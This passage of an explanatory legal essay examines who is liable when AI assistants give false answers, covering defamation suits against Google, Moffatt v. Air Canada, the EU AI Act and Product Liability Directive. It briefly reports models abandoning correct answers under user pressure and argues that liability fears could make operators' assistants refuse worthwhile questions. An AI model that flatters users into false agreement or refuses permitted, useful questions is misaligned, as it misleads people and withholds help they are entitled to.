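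The outcome is harder to predict if the operator's software cut off the end of the article, which reported the clinic's successful appeal. Everything the model read would still have come from the newspaper, but the cut would have made it misleading. *O'Kroley* suggests that a misleading extract can still be third-party content. A court might be less forgiving if the model then wrote a new sentence stating flatly that the clinic had lost its license.

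Searching the web therefore gives an operator a better argument under Section 230 than answering from the model's training, because the operator can point to a page and an author. It also makes the trace more important, because evidence of whether the search or the model failed could determine whether the company has a defence under Section 230 at all. The publishers in Munich could win without that evidence.

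The defence would also protect companies more than its German equivalent does. A German search engine has to act once a complaint alerts it to an obvious violation. American courts have generally held that Section 230 continues to protect a service after it learns that content is defamatory. If Section 230 covered generated summaries, a company might have no duty under defamation law to correct a false one, even after repeated complaints from the person it describes. That person could still sue the author of a false web page, but would have no author to sue if the model invented the claim.

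### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over false statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge's July 24 opinion, lists 22 of these statements, dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, criminal convictions, and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google didn't claim that any were true. It asked the court to dismiss the case before the parties exchanged evidence.

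The judge refused to dismiss the case but didn't find Google liable. At this stage, Delaware courts accept the plaintiff's allegations as true and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. The opinion never mentions Section 230, so it doesn't address whether that law protects generated text.

The opinion also contains little about search. It names Bard, Gemini and Gemma, and refers to all of Google's AI products together as "Google AI", but it doesn't discuss AI Overviews or whether any tool searched the web before answering. Starbuck alleges that the tools made up their sources. If so, no web page contributed to the false statements, and the case may be about what models invent rather than how they use search results.

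Google argued that Starbuck had failed to adequately allege three things: that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with the required state of mind, and that he suffered the kind of harm Tennessee law requires. The judge found his allegations sufficient on all three points. His description of fear for himself and his family, for example, was enough to allege harm.

Some of the evidence for the first two points came from the AI's own output. According to Starbuck, this output included admissions that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disliked politically. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the same AI he accused of lying about him. The judge replied that the admissions might be true and that the parties could investigate them later.

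That was all the procedure required, but the admissions are weak evidence. A model keeps no memory between calls, so it can't count the users it has misled unless other software gives it the number. It also has no built-in record of why its developers trained it as they did. Google's logs would be a much better source for both claims. On the question of who saw the statements, the judge also pointed to allegations that two people had approached Starbuck about things Google's AI had told them.

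Because both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, he has to prove *actual malice*. This means showing that the people at Google responsible for the statements, not just the company in general, knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The standard suits newspapers, where an editor decides what to print, but no one at Google approves each chatbot reply.

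Complaints may fill that gap. Starbuck says he wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge hadn't seen the letters, but thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them. If Starbuck can prove this, he would need to show only that those people knew about the statements and did nothing, not that an employee wrote or approved them. The publishers in Munich had a much easier task, because a German court can order a company to stop without finding that anyone there was at fault.

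### Warnings, and the Georgia case

Google also argued that its tools warn users about mistakes, so no reasonable person would rely on them. It cited *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings and didn't believe the claim.

Adams found that Walters's case against OpenAI didn't help Google yet. The Georgia court had ruled after reviewing evidence about what the journalist saw and how he understood it. In Delaware, nobody had established which warnings appeared, when, or to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed a statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect a false answer about him, whereas Starbuck says he alerted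 Google beforehand.

The argument about warnings resembles the one about links in Munich, but a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A link at least lets readers check a particular claim, if they open it and the page contains the relevant information. Neither should count for much when the answer is detailed, confident and damaging. The warning was more persuasive in *Walters* because the only recipient was a journalist who doubted the answer. It would be less persuasive for an overview that thousands of people read in passing.

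### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 in a case much closer to the Munich one. The company alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, and that it lost customers as a result. As in Munich, the alleged error links a real company to wrongdoing and appears in text that Google displays above its search results.

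How much fault Wolf River has to prove depends on whether it counts as a public figure. If it doesn't, American law generally lets it win compensation by showing that Google was negligent, which is easier than proving actual malice. A court could then ask whether Google took reasonable care to check its overviews against their sources. The Munich judges considered such checks feasible, but their view doesn't bind an American court.

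The case is also a better test of Section 230 than Starbuck's. Google would have difficulty naming another provider of the information that the attorney general was suing Wolf River if it appeared on none of the linked pages, but its defence would be considerably stronger if one of them included it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the user brought the complaint. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the site said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

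Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

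The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Its answer is even stronger than the Munich court's answer to the same argument, because the airline's link led to the correct information, whereas the Munich publishers' critics would have found only an article about somebody else.

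*Moffatt* has limited value for deciding who is accountable for search-backed answers. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show that a language model was involved. The wrong answer was also about the airline's own fares, so Air Canada knew the correct policy and could have tested the chatbot against it.

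An operator whose assistant searches the web doesn't have that advantage. If a travel agency's assistant repeats an outdated fare rule from an airline's website, the agency could say the airline made the mistake. A court that followed *Moffatt* would still ask whether the agency had taken reasonable care, for example by checking the date on the page or telling the customer to confirm the rule before paying. The outcome might also depend on what the agency promised in its contract with the customer.

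## How do law and contracts divide responsibility among the companies involved?

The court cases about AI Overviews involved a single company, but many operators buy the model from one supplier and rely on another for search. Suppose an online shop in Germany launches an assistant under its own name in January 2027. The assistant runs on another company's model, whose built-in search uses a third company's index. A customer asks whether a portable heater switches itself off if it falls over. The assistant finds a review blog that confuses the heater with a more expensive one, and wrongly says yes. The customer buys the heater, a dog knocks it over, and it sets fire to the carpet.

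The customer loses €6,000 in wages and treatment costs, €4,000 of furniture, and a €1,500 laptop used only for work. In this example, the heater meets every safety rule, so its manufacturer isn't at fault.

The EU AI Act regulates the companies involved in producing the answer, but the customer would have to seek compensation under other laws. The companies' contracts affect how much of that cost they can pass on to each other.

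### Providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, the shop is a provider because the assistant carries its name, even though another company trained the model. It's also a deployer, because it uses the assistant to serve customers. If it had rented a finished chatbot under a software firm's brand, the software firm would be the provider and the shop only a deployer.

The company that trained the model has a separate role as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The search supplier and the blog's author have no role of their own in this example. The customer doesn't either, because personal use doesn't make someone a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

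The Act also requires some of these companies to pass information along the supply chain. Under Article 53, the model provider has to give companies that build on its model documentation about what the model can and can't do. This duty began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

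Article 25 goes further by requiring companies that supply tools, services or components to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules for those start in December 2027 at the earliest. A shop's product assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. The Act therefore doesn't oblige the search supplier to tell the shop anything, including how it ranks pages about product safety.

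The amendment that postponed these rules, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also sets out what the original provider must do when another company turns its ordinary system into a high-risk one. The provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

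### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies to ordinary assistants too, and most of it took effect on August 2, 2026. Its main duties are:

- **Telling people they are dealing with AI.** The provider has to design the assistant so that users know this from the start, unless it is obvious.
- **Marking the output.** The provider has to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026.
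- **Labeling some published text.** The deployer has to label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

The Commission counts consumer safety as a matter of public interest. A private reply about the heater probably isn't published text, but it might need a label if the shop posted it on the heater's product page. For a review to count, someone with relevant knowledge would have to examine the substance, not just correct the spelling.

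A voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content describes how companies can meet the marking and labeling duties. The Commission finalized it on June 10, 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* Providers who follow it generally have to use several layers of machine-readable marks, as Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply, while others have to show it another way and may receive more questions from regulators. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI system.

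None of these duties requires an answer to be true. The shop's assistant could identify itself as AI, mark its text correctly, and still describe a safety switch that does not exist.

The fines also don't compensate the customer. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A national authority would supervise the shop. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model, as well as those built into very large search engines, and its fines go into the EU budget. The customer can file a complaint, but the Act gives them no right to damages. A breach of the Act might still help the customer in a separate lawsuit if it contributed to the harm. A missing AI label would be weak evidence in the heater case, since a customer who knew they were talking to a machine could have believed the same false answer.

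### Can a false answer be a defective product?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does make manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly adds software to the definition of a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

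It isn't clear that the Directive covers the heater answer. Recital 13, part of the Directive's explanatory introduction, includes AI systems in the software covered and notes that software can cause damage "through its execution", as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. But the same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem under the old directive in 2021. A column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The Court ruled that wrong advice about using another physical item didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

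The shop could argue that its assistant's reply, too, was only wrong advice about another item. The customer could answer that the software itself is the defective product, because it treated a page about one heater as evidence about another. This argument would be stronger if the blog had been right and the model had misread it, because the software would then have created the false claim. If the assistant accurately repeated a false sentence from the blog, the case looks more like the newspaper's. A court could still find the software defective for giving safety advice without checking the manual, but the Directive leaves that uncertain.

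### Which harms count

If the court accepts that the assistant was defective, the customer can claim €10,000 for the injury and the furniture. The Directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work

That leaves out the laptop, as well as money that someone loses without any of these harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. If the shop's assistant had only persuaded the customer to buy an overpriced heater, the Directive wouldn't cover the customer's loss.

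Damage to reputation isn't on the list either, and only natural persons can claim, so the Munich publishers could not have used the Directive. If an answer falsely accused someone of a crime, they might try to claim for a resulting psychiatric illness, but they would still have to show that the software was unsafe. Other national laws on contracts, negligence and defamation remain available.

### Who has to pay the customer

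The table shows how the two laws classify the parties.

| Party | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Provider and deployer of the assistant | Manufacturer |
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Probably manufacturer of a component |
| Search supplier | No role of its own here | Possibly provider of a related service |
| Blog's author | None | None |
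| Customer | None | Injured person |

The shop counts as a manufacturer because it developed the assistant or put its name on it. It is liable for defective components it chose to use, including the model. The model provider is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective.

A *related service* is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and the Directive treats it as a component. The assistant can't search the web without the search supplier, so the supplier's service probably qualifies. But the supplier would be liable only if its service was defective. Accurately copying a page that contains a mistake probably isn't a defect, since a search index is supposed to show what the web contains.

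If several companies are liable, the customer can demand the full €10,000 from any of them. The blog's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the shop owes the customer, but a court may reduce the award if the customer was at fault, for instance by ignoring a warning in the heater's manual. The shop also can't exclude this liability in the assistant's terms of use.

The customer has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Once the customer shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it has. This could include the trace, which is considerably better evidence than a customer's screenshot. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But a shop that uses server-side search may hold only encrypted page text, so the customer might have to bring a claim against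 the model provider to get the rest.

The duty covers only evidence that a company has. If the shop never stored a trace, a court might not treat the missing trace as a refusal to disclose evidence. The court could still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely.

### Start date and national laws

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, and the EU corrected it in May, as noted in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Under the original date, neither directive would have covered a product launched on December 9, because the old one covers only products from before that day.

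The shop's assistant launches in January 2027, so the new rules cover it. An assistant launched in November 2026 would stay under the old rules, though a later update might bring it under the new ones if it changes the product enough. Assistants change constantly, and courts will have to decide when switching to a new model makes an assistant a new product.

Each EU country also has to pass its own law. When Reed Smith surveyed the 27 countries less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in the week of October 9, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German law also lets consumers claim for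 lost data.

Austria is behind on implementing the Directive. Five days before the deadline, its government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive generally doesn't create obligations between private parties until national law puts it into effect. An Austrian customer with the same burns might therefore have to rely on the older law, which the judge would interpret as far as possible in line with the Directive. The customer might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

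### What the companies agree among themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revise their terms often, so an operator has to check the version it accepted. Terms and developer guides from 2023 to 2025 divided the work as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator has to display | Visible, clickable citations within the text | Citations to the original source, if it shows Claude's output directly | Google's search suggestions next to the answer, without altering either |
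| Who checks the answer | The operator, with human review where appropriate | The operator, who also has to tell users to check factual claims | The user of the service, who should be careful before relying on or publishing it |
| What the company covers for paying business customers | Certain intellectual property claims | Certain intellectual property claims | Certain intellectual property claims, for listed cloud services |

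All three make their customer responsible for checking answers. This is reasonable when that customer knows the subject better, as a shop should know its own heaters. It's less reasonable when the shop uses server-side search, because it has agreed to check answers without being able to see all the evidence behind them.

An *indemnity* is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. The ones in the table concern copyright and similar rights, so they would help if the assistant copied a protected text but wouldn't cover a burned hand or a false accusation. OpenAI could withdraw its indemnity for output if the customer had ignored its citation or safety features, which gives operators a financial reason to display the links.

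Contracts can also require customers to protect the model provider. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to their applications. If the shop's injured customer sued the model provider directly, a clause like this could make the shop cover the provider's costs.

These terms bind only the companies that accepted them. The injured customer never agreed that the shop should check the answer, and a person falsely accused in an answer may not know which model wrote it. A disclaimer between the shop and the model provider therefore can't take away either person's rights. But the two of them usually can't enforce the clauses that would help them, such as the duty to show citations.

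### How the bill can stay with the shop

Suppose the shop pays the customer the full €10,000, and a court decides that the model provider should bear 40% of it. The Directive lets the shop seek a contribution under national law. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally limited what they owed a business customer to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months. The most the shop could recover is then

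*R* = min(*s* × *L*, *C*)

where *s* is the model provider's share, *L* is the loss and *C* is the contractual limit. If the shop paid €900 in fees that year and national law upholds the limit, it recovers €900 instead of €4,000 and bears the other €9,100 itself.

The Directive bans such limits only when they are used against the injured person. It also allows a large manufacturer that uses software from a very small firm to make a binding agreement not to seek any contribution from that firm. It has no matching protection for a small shop that buys from a large model provider.

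The shop would find it even harder to recover its losses from the search supplier, because the two have no contract when search comes with the model. The shop could try to recover from the blog's author, but it would have to show that the author owed it a duty of care, and a hobbyist may be unable to pay.

### Principles for assigning responsibility

The laws in this example combine several ideas about who ought to pay, and those ideas can point to different companies.

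**Control** is the most familiar basis for dividing responsibility: whoever could have changed the result should answer for it. The shop chose the tool, wrote the system prompt and could have restricted safety questions to manufacturers' manuals. The model provider controlled the model's training and, with server-side search, how much of each page reached the model. This supports shared liability but doesn't determine each company's share.

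Under **knowledge after notice**, a company becomes responsible once someone tells it about an error. German courts apply this rule to ordinary search results, and the complaints in the Munich case counted against Google. The rule is fair to companies that can't foresee every mistake, but it doesn't protect the first person harmed. If nobody discovers the false answer until the customer's fire, the rule helps only later customers.

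The **benefit** principle assigns the loss to those who profit from the activity. The shop sold the heater, while the model provider and search supplier may have earned only a few cents from the answer. Both can spread the cost of accidents across their prices, which an injured customer can't do. But a company may profit from an answer even if it had no practical way to prevent the error.

**Prevention at least cost** is a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Suppose customers ask the shop 2,000 safety questions a year. Checking the manual for five minutes per question would take them about 167 hours, worth €2,500 at €15 an hour. A programmer could make the assistant answer such questions from the manuals for €1,000.

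A formula by the American judge Learned Hand, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, can test whether either precaution is worthwhile. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the loss. With a 10% chance per year of a fire that costs €11,500, the expected loss is €1,150. On these invented figures, the shop's €1,000 fix is worth making, but it isn't worth having every customer check every answer.

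The calculation is unreliable for a new assistant because nobody knows *P*. The cheapest fix also depends on the fault. If the model had misread a correct manual, the model provider might be able to prevent the error for less than it would cost thousands of shops to check the model's answers separately.

### When the user takes the blame

The contracts shift responsibility toward the people with the least control. The model provider tells the shop to check the answer, and the shop tells the customer to do the same. If the customer relies on the answer without checking it, the shop can argue that the customer was careless.

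In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a *moral crumple zone* when they take the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice interfered with the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. They received much of the blame, although the automation had contributed to the situation and affected their ability to handle it.

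Elish wrote about people whose job was to supervise a machine. The closest match in the shop would be an employee who has to approve 500 answers a day and is blamed for missing a wrong one. The customer has even less control and never agreed to supervise the assistant.

Still, users sometimes contribute to a false answer. In tests by Pagadala and colleagues, some models abandoned correct answers when a user insisted on a wrong one. A customer who types "I know it has a safety switch, just confirm it" is pressing the model to agree. Under the Directive's rule on the injured person's fault, a court can reduce the award to account for this. The danger is that a court might do the same to anyone who read a general warning and didn't check the answer, which would let the warning shift the loss to the user.

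### The argument against broad liability

Broad liability could also make operators withhold useful answers. An operator pays for the harm an answer causes but receives only a small part of its value. Let *b* be what the operator earns from an answer, *h* the expected harm it has to pay for, and *v* the answer's value to everyone. The operator will refuse to answer a question worth answering whenever

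*b* < *h* < *v*

If an answer earns the shop one cent but carries five cents of expected liability, the shop does better by refusing to answer. If that answer is worth 50 cents to customers, they lose 45 cents of net value each time. Some could lose much more, because a correct warning about a heater can prevent a fire. Chatbots already leave some useful questions unanswered, as the voting tests in Spanish showed, and an operator worried about lawsuits might make its assistant refuse more often.

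The argument is strongest against rules that make a company pay for every false sentence. The Directive is much narrower because it requires a defect and one of the listed harms, so it gives operators little reason to refuse questions about history or film, for example. For safety questions, the shop could also direct customers to the manual instead of refusing, although an assistant that always did this would be less useful.

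EU lawmakers disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her reply answers the complaint that AI companies are unregulated, but the Act doesn't help someone who needs compensation.

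Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The comparison works well for an AI agent that damages a computer by itself. It fits the heater answer less well, because a false sentence starts a fire only if somebody acts on it.
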